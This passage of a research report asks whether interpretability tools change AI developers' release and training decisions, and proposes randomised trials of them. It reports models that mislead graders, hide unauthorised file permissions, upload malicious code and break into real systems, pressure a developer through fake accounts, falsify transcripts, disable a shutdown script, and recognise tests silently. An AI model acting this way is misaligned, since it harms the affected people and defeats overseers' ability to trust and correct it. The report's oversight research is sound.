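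These models have about a billion parameters and their quirks are harmless, so the percentages may not apply to a large model that deceives its users. The test conditions also fairly strongly favored the tools, because the oracles received the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model without the quirk. Developers of frontier models often have no such clean version for comparison, and the tools generally did worse without one.

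The spread matters for any decision that relies on a measured success rate. In the invented release decision used earlier, an audit that wrongly flagged 10% of sound models was worth 3.8 if it caught 70% of flawed ones. It would be worth about 1.5 if it caught 41%, and nothing if it caught 11%, because too few flagged models would then be flawed to justify a delay. A developer that tested the audit on only one type of model with planted behaviours could easily buy a tool that is useless against the flaws in its own models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models built in many different ways, including distilled ones.

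### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can avoid the problem of artificial traces by studying behaviour that arose on its own, but then they don't know the cause in advance. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations without a known cause by testing whether they help someone predict how a model's behaviour changes when the prompt changes, as a correct explanation should.

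The CHIVE system uses prompts that come mostly from real conversations with chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and Claude Opus 4.6 looks for anything unexpected in the answers. An agent then edits the prompt to find out what causes the behaviour, collecting 30 new answers after each edit. Finally, a separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

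In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrote that the function's output could not go above "max", but it can, because the code adds "min" to the result. The names caused most of these errors. When the agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers.

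The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the doubtful cases in between. The false claims are still plausible, because the agent had chosen to test each of those edits. A second AI model, the predictor, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In some runs it can also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

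None of the tools helped. The table shows how well the predictor ranked true claims above false ones, measured by AUROC, for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Help given | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Opus and GPT-5.5 did about as well with the tools as without them, while the NLA and SAE made Gemini significantly worse. The experimenters include inventors of activation oracles and of NLAs, so they had good reason to give the tools a fair chance.

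The researchers also varied the test in several ways, and the tools gave no uplift in any of them. Changing the number of times Opus could consult a tool, or the number of words it could examine each time, changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. For short conversations, the researchers gave Opus the NLA's output for every word at once, in case it had been choosing the wrong words. They rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 try to improve them overnight. They also repeated the test on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and on all 4,433 claims about Gemma, including those they had excluded because the cause was vague or the edit changed several things.

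Interpretability tools also did not help when Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, although that reasoning could be misleading. For example, when the model had to choose two shows from a list and write a story about them, it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 answers.

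### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and some of these changes were improvements. In one example, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The code was an artefact of a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. The predictor's first answer attributed the error to other signs of a decompiler in the prompt. The NLA's output mentioned compiler optimisation throughout but never mentioned decompilers, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. The predictor then correctly predicted that the error would remain without those signs.

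In another example, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named one. Gemma chose "xqc", a channel name it copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The NLA's output at that point referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly decided that the default setting didn't matter. Without the NLA, it had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and answered correctly.

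The NLA mostly made the predictor more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on the others. A team could get much the same trade-off without the tool by requiring a higher probability before accepting a claim.

Karvonen and colleagues think the tools failed because they describe what is in a model's activations but not how one thing affects another. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but it explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already learn from the conversation.

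This would explain why the same tools do better in auditing games. Narrow training can leave a concept in the model's activations that has nothing to do with the prompt, such as a secret word or the Oxford study, and an auditor can succeed by looking for such unrelated concepts. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often one of many visible parts of the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which one matters. The explanation is plausible, but Karvonen and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call the uplift in auditing games clear. In AuditBench, the uplift was modest and limited to certain models.

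The researchers leave open whether activations lack information about causes or current tools fail to extract it. If the information is missing, auditors would need methods that examine how a model's parts affect one another. If it is present, training the tools on data from CHIVE might help. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour, and it became about as good at this as Opus. But another model learned to predict Qwen's behaviour equally well from the same data, so there was no sign that Qwen was using special access to its own activations.

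CHIVE tested the tools only as aids to reading. It excluded steering and other methods that change a model's activations because they could come close to revealing the answer, which changing the prompt would reveal outright. The experiment therefore can't show whether those methods help auditors. The best possible score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

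A developer with this kind of question should run the edit. A full CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model, plus the cost of running the target model. Interpretability tools are most needed for questions that no edit could answer. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on questions with checkable answers is a bad sign for those harder cases.

How bad a sign this is depends on the question. In the blackmail test, a developer would want to know whether Opus 4.6 suspected that the scenario was artificial, and whether that suspicion was why it behaved well. The first question is about what the activations contain, which an NLA describes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, NLA signs of such suspicion tended to become less frequent, as they should if the readings are sound. The second question is about cause and effect,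 like the ones in CHIVE. Reading the activations is unlikely to answer it, so the developer would need an intervention such as steering.

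## When have interpretability findings changed what a developer did?

Developers use interpretability tools on models they are about to release, and sometimes publish their findings. No public report appears to describe a finding that stopped or delayed a release. The known effects are smaller, such as exposing a fault in training data or adding a check to later audits.

By Orgad and colleagues' standard, a finding counts only if the developer would have acted differently without it. Developers rarely say what they would otherwise have done, so the table's last column is a judgement based on the other evidence the developers had. All six cases come from Anthropic. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 are newer than Opus 4.6.

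| Finding | What followed | Would cheaper evidence have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 fixated on the user's supposed first language | Researchers found faulty training data | Probably |
| Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when it was less able to recognise tests | Later audits used the same method | Probably not |
| Opus 4.6 recognised some tests without saying so | Researchers planned similar checks for future audits | Partly |
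| Mythos Preview made a false statement to mislead a grader | No reported change | Yes, for spotting the false statement |
| Mythos 5 knew that its reckless actions broke the rules | Anthropic released the model | Yes, for spotting the recklessness |
| Mythos 5 may not have believed its own claims to be in a simulation | Anthropic revised its account of an incident | Probably |

### Russian replies and faulty training data

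The best-documented case is the fault that made early versions of Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in other languages. In one transcript, the output of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) already referred to Russian at a point in the prompt before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint of a Russian speaker. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

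The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched languages, to a different language in each. In every transcript, the NLA's output repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote any of it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be inferring the user's "real" language from almost no evidence, which led the researchers to the half-translated training examples. They don't report what Anthropic then did with the data.

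A developer could have found the same examples more easily with a language detector, by flagging every training example with an English prompt and a response in another language. This would also flag legitimate translation exercises, but the developer could filter those out. Thinking of the search was harder than running it, and the NLA's output was useful mainly as a source of the idea.

### Could a model have guessed the cause?

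Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the NLA paper, doubt that anyone needed the tool for that step. In an appendix to their CHIVE paper, they test whether a language model can guess the causes in four of the NLA case studies from a description of the behaviour alone.

Three of these are the foreign-language replies, the ignored calculator result and the planned rhyme. In the fourth, which the researchers call answer thrashing, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a maths problem was 24 but kept giving 48. The published explanation is that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer.

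Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without mentioning its cause, then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 ten times each for their top five explanations. Another model judged which explanation, if any, matched the published cause. The training data for both Opus models predates the NLA paper, so they couldn't have learned the answers from it.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess right | Opus 4.1, right within three | Opus 4.5, first guess right | Opus 4.5, right within three |
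|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-language replies | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignored calculator result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Across all 80 lists, the published cause came first in 57 and within the first three in 74.

The test may make guessing look easier than it is. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, so they could have included helpful details without meaning to. Earlier work had also reported the same kind of planning in Claude Haiku 3.5's poetry, and the guessing models' training data may have included those reports.

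But one of the cases was weak evidence for the tool, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected that memorised wrong answers caused the answer thrashing before they used the NLA to investigate.

The NLA probably saved Anthropic some time in finding the cause of the Russian replies. If checking each possible cause takes a day, a developer working through a list of guesses would usually find the faulty data within three days, although four of Opus 4.5's ten lists would have taken longer or failed. Saving a day or two is useful during training, but it is much less impressive than finding a cause nobody would have thought of.

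Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If each guess takes a day to check, the developer also needs a way to choose among them. Interpretability tools did not help with that choice in CHIVE's main experiment. The researchers accept that the tools can be useful for generating ideas in other work, such as scanning many transcripts for anything unusual.

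### The case for unprompted readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote a partial reply before the guessing test. They argue that an unprompted reading is stronger evidence than an activation oracle's answer to a leading question, such as whether the model thinks the user is Russian. The NLA's reading was unprompted, since nobody had mentioned Russian to it.

For illustration, suppose that the NLA and the oracle both report "Russian" 90% of the time when the activations contain that idea. When the activations don't contain it, the NLA mentions Russian 1% of the time, but the oracle says yes to the leading question 30% of the time. The NLA's report would then multiply the odds that the idea is present by 90, while the oracle's would multiply them by only three.

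The argument is a good reason to prefer NLAs to oracles here, but it doesn't answer Karvonen and colleagues. A developer who can check a guess by searching the data can use one from Opus 4.1, even though it is no evidence about Opus 4.6. The strength of an unprompted reading matters most when no such check exists, as when an auditor wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

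Even an unprompted reading can contain guesswork. The model that writes the NLA's explanations first trained on Opus 4.5's imagined summaries of what a language model would be thinking as it read a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and warn that the NLA could infer things that are not in the activation.

The calculator case suggests that the readings could also help a developer tell whether a model planned to deceive a user. Opus 4.6 silently ignored a calculator's wrong result, and the NLA's output referred to deception only at the point where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to hide it. A list of possible causes couldn't have shown which of the two explanations was more likely. However, the reading is hard to verify, and the researchers don't report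 any change to the model as a result.

### Did anyone redesign a test?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides the strongest case for an interpretability finding that easier-to-obtain evidence could not readily replace. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes misbehaviour that appeared in Anthropic's alignment tests only when researchers steered the model's activations to suppress its recognition that it was being tested. Without steering, they would have had to build more realistic tests and hope that the model didn't recognise those too.

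Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, but the method became part of its later audits. For Opus 4.6, the auditors ran nine alignment tests with increasingly strong steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. On six of them, Opus 4.6 showed almost no sign of recognising a test in its writing or activations, even without steering. On the other three, the signs faded as the steering grew stronger. The system card for Mythos Preview, a report that Anthropic published with the model, also has a section on suppressing evaluation awareness.

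Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They translated the activations at 50 random points in each response and counted the model as aware if any translation referred to being tested. They applied this measure to seven alignment and nine capability evaluations. Awareness exceeded 5% on ten of the 16, and the model never voiced it on seven of those ten.

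The count of ten is only a rough guide. On transcripts of ordinary internal coding work, the same method flagged two of 50, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. If the evaluations also had 50 transcripts each, three flags would exceed 5%. An evaluation with a true rate of 4% would get at least three flags about a third of the time.

A low reading is not much reassurance either. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. The researchers sampled only 50 points from responses thousands of words long, but the NLA often found no sign of awareness even in activations right beside the model's explicit statements. They advise using the measure to compare one test with another, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

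How much a model's awareness of being tested matters also depends on the evaluation. A model that recognises a chemistry exam will probably answer the same way unless it is hiding its ability. On an alignment test, the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried making 11 evaluations more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote one exam question as a message from a chemist who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

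However, this was an experiment, and the researchers don't report that Anthropic replaced any of the original tests or discounted any results because of the readings. They say only that they plan to include NLA checks in future audits. A developer could also rewrite its tests without looking inside the model, since another copy of Claude was able to judge which version seemed more realistic. The NLA added evidence that the rewriting had worked.

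Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reported that the model still showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always voice it. Anthropic also introduced more detailed ways to measure this awareness. So far, the main documented effect of these findings has been further measurement.

### Holding back one model and releasing another

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. The evidence came from testing what the model could do, not from reading its activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, for defensive work.

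For the first time, Anthropic also reviewed a model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use. It did this, again, because of the model's expected capabilities. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

Interpretability was a large part of the assessment that followed and takes up about 30 pages of the system card. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, an automated system used sparse autoencoder features to look for signs of reward hacking, deception and distress in samples of the model's training transcripts.

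In one training transcript, the instructions told Mythos Preview not to use macros (shortcuts that run a longer series of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The NLA's output described this line as a trick to mislead the grader, an intention the model never stated in writing. A simple search of the program would have found both the macro and the false statement, but the NLA added evidence about the motive. That evidence could help the training team decide whether to correct the grader or look for a wider problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report whether Anthropic did either.

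Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a similar case. Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it wasn't supposed to change, then removed the evidence and described this as innocent tidying. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and a tool that translated the activations into English produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for the action. Someone reading the code could have seen the unauthorised permission and its removal, but might have believed the model's explanation.

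Neither finding seems to have changed Anthropic's overall verdict. The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by essentially every available measure, but warned that the model's rare failures could be very concerning.

Mythos 5 is a better test of whether such findings affect releases, because Anthropic did release it. Anthropic reported in the system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it internally represented these actions as transgressive. Behavioural tests could reveal the recklessness, but the internal evidence helped explain it, which matters for training. Clearer rules may be enough if a model doesn't represent an action as forbidden, but if it does and acts anyway, the developer probably has to change what training rewards.

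Mythos 5 later turned out to have behaved much more recklessly than these tests suggested. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The interpretability finding pointed to the right kind of problem but gave the company too little evidence of how serious it was.

### What explained the hacking incidents?

The September assessment concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

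Anthropic found the incidents without interpretability. In its broadest search, it scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, admitting that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

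Several kinds of evidence supported the change in the case of Mythos 5:

- When researchers reran parts of the exercise with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- In its written reasoning, the model sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated.
- Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real when they saw the same computer output without the preceding events.
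- The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.
- Interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than it was.

The first four kinds of evidence require only the transcripts and the ability to run the model, so Anthropic would probably have changed its mind without the fifth.

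The timing supports this conclusion, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named both alignment problems and announced changes in response on 31 August, before the September assessment. The interpretability work may have influenced that post, but the assessment still described the interpretability results as weak evidence.

Anthropic has since added tests based on the incidents, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted systems. Reading the transcripts would have been enough to suggest this test. The company also searched its training data for a cause but found no single one. The Russian replies, which were traced to one kind of malformed example, were a much easier fault to explain than a general tendency.

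Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claims to be in a simulation misled them too. This strengthens the case for looking inside models, since a monitor that read activations might be harder to mislead. However, Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

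Interpretability might help to answer a question left by a separate incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one of those nine, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

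Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested. The answer could affect how far a developer trusts the newer models. With the available tools, researchers can look for signs of that realisation, but they have much more trouble establishing whether it caused the good behaviour.

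### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's most drastic known responses to safety problems came after its models misbehaved. It paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it separately restricted a model whose failures OpenAI's tests had missed.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched two reports on the Hugging Face breach for signs of interpretability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the first after investigating with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. Their 91-page report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic", and Henry found the same in OpenAI's own 51-page report.

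Relying on transcripts was risky because the agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete them. METR found successful but small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better attempts. Henry concludes that the people who most needed to see inside the model couldn't do so.

This is a reasonable argument for recording activations, but it doesn't show that OpenAI needed them to prevent the breach. According to OpenAI, its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier, but it wasn't running at the time. Turning on that monitor would have taken less effort than recording activations.

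OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. Google has also developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such probes can affect decisions every day by determining which cases get a closer look, even if no single finding is published as a case study. In Google DeepMind's investigation of the shutdown script that Gemini disabled, evidence that was easier to gather was enough.

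### A change in research priorities

Developers also decide what their interpretability researchers work on. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research.

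Reading what models write may be becoming a less effective way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If text monitors miss more problems, a probe that is no better than before will catch more of what they miss.

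The other main reason is that incident investigators want evidence of what a model was "thinking" when it acted, because their investigations often depend on it. Lindsey cites the September assessment and the one on the AISI tests as examples, but the September results also show how weak this evidence can still be.

Google DeepMind's team had turned to practical work a year earlier, after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Both teams now favour research that can be used sooner, but Anthropic explains its change more by the growing need for the tools than by the shortcomings of earlier methods. Neither team changed direction in response to a particular reading of a model's activations.

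### Why the public record is biased

Developers choose which cases to publish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented theirs partly to show readers what NLA explanations look like, so the cases are not a random sample of the tool's uses. If a team investigated 100 strange behaviours with an NLA and got a useful lead on four, it could publish only those four and make the tool look more reliable than it is. Researchers also have an interest in showing that their own tools are useful.

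The problem is worse because a case study usually describes how a finding led to an action, but not how long the team would have taken to reach the same point with a data search or a few guesses. Karvonen and colleagues made a rare attempt to find out with their guessing test, which they ran after the event.

Other omissions could make interpretability look less useful than it is. A company may keep details of its training data private for commercial reasons, or consider a small correction too routine to mention. It may also never publish anything about a model it abandons. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release, so if an internal finding had stopped the release of an earlier model, the public might not know.

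Outside investigators can correct some of these biases. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine its hacking incidents, read transcripts beyond those of the incidents, and speak with employees who may share confidential information. Such an investigation could reveal whether interpretability results influenced decisions in ways the company has not described.

The fact that no release has been stopped is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a good tool would justify stopping one major release in 50, there would be a 78% chance that it had stopped none after 12 releases. Developers may also be right to give current interpretability evidence little weight. Karvonen and colleagues observe that most interpretability examples in the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 come with caveats about how far to trust them.

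## What study would show that a tool improves decisions?

Developers' published accounts of interpretability findings rarely establish what would have happened without those findings. A randomised trial could show this. Researchers would give a tool's output to a randomly chosen group of decision-makers, then compare the quality of their decisions with those of a group that didn't receive it. Medical researchers have run similar trials of scans for decades.

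### Lessons from a cancer scan

Positron emission tomography (PET) can show where a cancer has spread. In the National Oncologic PET Registry, a large US before-and-after study, doctors recorded their plan for managing a patient's cancer, saw the scan, and recorded their plan again. Hillner, Siegel and colleagues reported in 2008 that doctors changed their plans after 36.5% of 22,975 scans.

The doctors evidently found the scans informative, but the registry had no comparison group. Some doctors might have changed their plans after any further test, or after reconsidering without one. The researchers also didn't measure whether patients did better under the new plans.

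A randomised test-and-treat trial follows patients beyond the treatment decision. In the PLUS trial (2002), van Tinteren, Hoekstra and colleagues assigned 188 Dutch patients with suspected lung cancer to the usual tests, with or without PET. They counted futile operations, such as those where the disease proved to be benign or the cancer came back within a year. Futile operations were performed on 41% of the patients who had only the usual tests and 21% of those who also had PET, so adding the scan spared about one patient in five a futile operation.

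PET did less well in a similar Australian trial of 183 patients with early-stage lung cancer. Viney and colleagues (2004) found no significant difference in the number of operations avoided. The scan led to further tests or a change of management for 13% of patients. For another 13%, it provided information that could have affected their management but didn't. A trial like this measures a tool together with the people who act on its results, so a finding from one AI company may not hold at another.

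### Why changed decisions are not enough

Suppose reviewers conduct 200 mock release reviews, 40 of them for models with a serious flaw. As in the earlier release example, delaying a flawed model saves $80 million, and delaying a sound one wastes $20 million. After reading a tool's output, the reviewers change 55 of their decisions.

| Change of decision | Model | Reviews | Effect ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
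| Release to delay | Flawed | 5 | +400 |
| Release to delay | Sound | 8 | −160 |
| Delay to release | Flawed | 12 | −960 |
| Delay to release | Sound | 30 | +600 |
| Total | | 55 | −120 |

In this invented example, 35 of the 55 changes are correct, and accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points. But the company is $120 million worse off, because the tool mostly reassured people and 12 of those reassurances were wrong. Each wrong reassurance loses as much money as four correct releases gain. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the tool changed more than a quarter of decisions and made them more accurate, even if using it was a mistake.

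### A trial built on mock release reviews

In a mock release review, reviewers judge models, and the organisers already know which ones are flawed. The method that Guo and colleagues propose can describe any decision, as long as the true state can be defined and the decision-maker is uncertain about it. For the mock review, the organisers would train a serious flaw into one model in five and give the others the same kinds of training with harmless content, so that reviewers couldn't recognise the flawed models by signs of extra training.

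Organisers have to check that each flaw appears in the model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for AuditBench by generating 50 scenarios for each model and having a language model score how strongly each response showed the intended behaviour.

Before the reviews start, the organisers should publish the two possible actions, the losses and the resulting action threshold of 20%. They should also tell reviewers that 20% of the models have a flaw. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a reviewer who delays too many models is misreading the evidence or is more afraid of a bad release. Information is most valuable when the share of flawed models equals the threshold, as it does here, so the trial would show the tool at its most useful.

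Each reviewer reads the results of the behavioural tests, spends a few hours with the model, and writes down a decision and the probability that the model has a flaw. Only then does a computer randomly choose what the reviewer sees next:

- the tool's real output
- a sham output that looks similar
- the results of extra behavioural tests that cost as much as the tool

The reviewer then records a decision and a probability again. All three groups get the same amount of time, so the effect of reconsidering should be the same in each group. Researchers should compare the final decisions of everyone assigned to each group, including reviewers who ignored what they received, because a tool that people don't use hasn't helped them.

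The recorded probabilities help to show whether a reviewer's mistake was in the estimate or in the choice. Guo and colleagues show how to score a stated probability by the payoff of the action it implies. A reviewer who thinks there is a 30% chance of a flaw gets the score for delaying, because 30% is above the threshold. If the same reviewer then releases the model, the mistake was in how they chose, and a more accurate tool wouldn't fix it.

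The trial needs a sham output because an output can influence people without informing them, as random highlighting did in the hotel-review experiment. For a natural language autoencoder, the sham could be explanations of a different model's activations on the same prompts. For a probe, the organisers could shuffle its scores between models, so that the number of alarms stays the same but they carry no information about any particular model.

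If the real output leads to no better decisions than the sham, its content isn't helping. But a sham can mislead people, which would make the real tool look good by comparison. The tool should therefore also have to improve decisions more than the extra behavioural tests do.

Reviewers should know in advance that some outputs will be fake. This may make them more sceptical of the real ones, so the trial could underestimate how much people would rely on the tool in normal use. Fake outputs are unsuitable for live decisions, where false reassurance could do harm.

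Scoring the decisions is simple, since the organisers know which models have a flaw. The trial needs judges only if reviewers also have to explain what is wrong, as they would to help a team retrain the model. The judges shouldn't know which group an explanation came from, so someone should remove phrases such as "the SAE feature" that would reveal it. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and a trial could do the same if people checked a sample of its verdicts.

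### How large would the trial have to be?

AuditBench provides a realistic estimate of the effect to look for: on its easiest group of models, a white-box tool raised the agents' success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, on average. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the conventional 5% significance level. For success rates p1 and p2, the number of independent runs they need in each group is:

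n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With AuditBench's figures, n = 7.85 × 0.489 / 0.00449, or about 855. As the difference grows, n falls quickly. Detecting an effect as large as the one in the PLUS trial takes only about 80 patients in each group.

Repeated runs on one model are not independent, because some models are much easier to audit than others. If the correlation between runs on the same model is 0.5, a trial that uses different models in each group needs 1 + (m − 1) × 0.5 times as many runs as it would if runs were independent, where m is the number of runs per model. AuditBench had 16 runs per model for each tool, so the multiplier is 8.5. Each group would need about 7,270 runs on 455 models, but AuditBench has only 14 models of this type.

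Researchers can save most of this effort by pairing, which means auditing the same models with and without the tool.

| Design | Runs in each group | Models in total |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, one run on each | 855 | 1,710 |
| Different models, 16 runs on each | 7,270 | 910 |
| Same models, tool helps all of them equally | 430 | 27 |
| Same models, tool helps some much more than others | 1,550 | 97 |

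Pairing removes the effect of some models being harder than others, because the researchers compare each model with itself. It can't remove variation in how much the tool helps, and AuditBench's tools helped far more on some models than on others. The last row assumes that the tool's effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between models. Extra runs would then be a poor substitute for extra models, because the trial would need about 70 models even with unlimited runs on each.

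These figures cover only flawed models, because AuditBench has no sound ones. If one model in five is flawed, a trial with 97 flawed models also needs 388 sound ones. The organisers could make half the models flawed and reweight the results, but reviewers who knew that half were flawed would delay release more often than they normally would.

An AI agent can audit the same model twice, first with the tool and then without it, because it can start the second audit with no memory of the first. A person would remember the model, so each human reviewer can use the tool on half of their models, with one person reviewing a given model with the tool and another reviewing it without.

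Safety staff time is expensive, which limits how small an effect a human trial can detect. Suppose 24 staff each spend half a day on each of eight models, and the organisers divide the reviews equally among the three groups, giving 64 reviews per group. Even if the reviews were independent, the trial could reliably detect only a rise of about 24 percentage points or more, such as from 40% to 64%. A developer would do better to run the large trial with AI agents, then use a smaller human trial to check whether people respond to the output roughly as the agents do.

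A developer choosing a tool for its own use can pick the option that did better in a small trial. Large samples matter more when the developer wants to convince regulators or other companies.

### What mock reviews leave unproved

A trial on real releases would take 32 years to collect the 160 cases needed to detect an effect as large as the one in the PLUS trial, assuming five major releases a year. Training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, offer more decisions to study, such as whether to let staff use the latest version.

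They may also be where some of the most important decisions arise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem began much earlier in development.

However, checkpoints from one training run have a lot in common. If the correlation between their results is 0.9, 20 checkpoints provide about as much information as one independent model. Neither checkpoints nor mock reviews can show how executives would respond to the tool's output when a lot of revenue is at stake.

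For real models, the organisers may never learn whether a serious flaw was present. Guo and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor must decide whether to do a biopsy. If the doctor doesn't do one, nobody finds out whether the patient had the disease, so the researchers give that choice a fixed value.

A developer can do somewhat better, because it can keep testing a model after delaying it. Months later, an independent panel could judge whether the model was flawed, using everything learned since the decision. The panel must not see the interpretability output, or its judgment would partly depend on the tool being evaluated. This method still fails if nobody ever finds a real flaw, because the panel would then count the tool's correct warning as a false alarm.

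Planted flaws avoid that uncertainty, but they may be easier to find than natural ones. Organisers should plant them in several ways, including by distillation. They could also add archived checkpoints with natural flaws that the developer has since confirmed, such as the early versions of Opus 4.6 that replied in the wrong language. The reviewers must not have heard about those flaws.

An archive still contains only flaws that somebody noticed. Existing tests caught many of them, so the archive is probably biased in favour of those tests. It also provides little evidence about a model that has learned to hide its aims from them.

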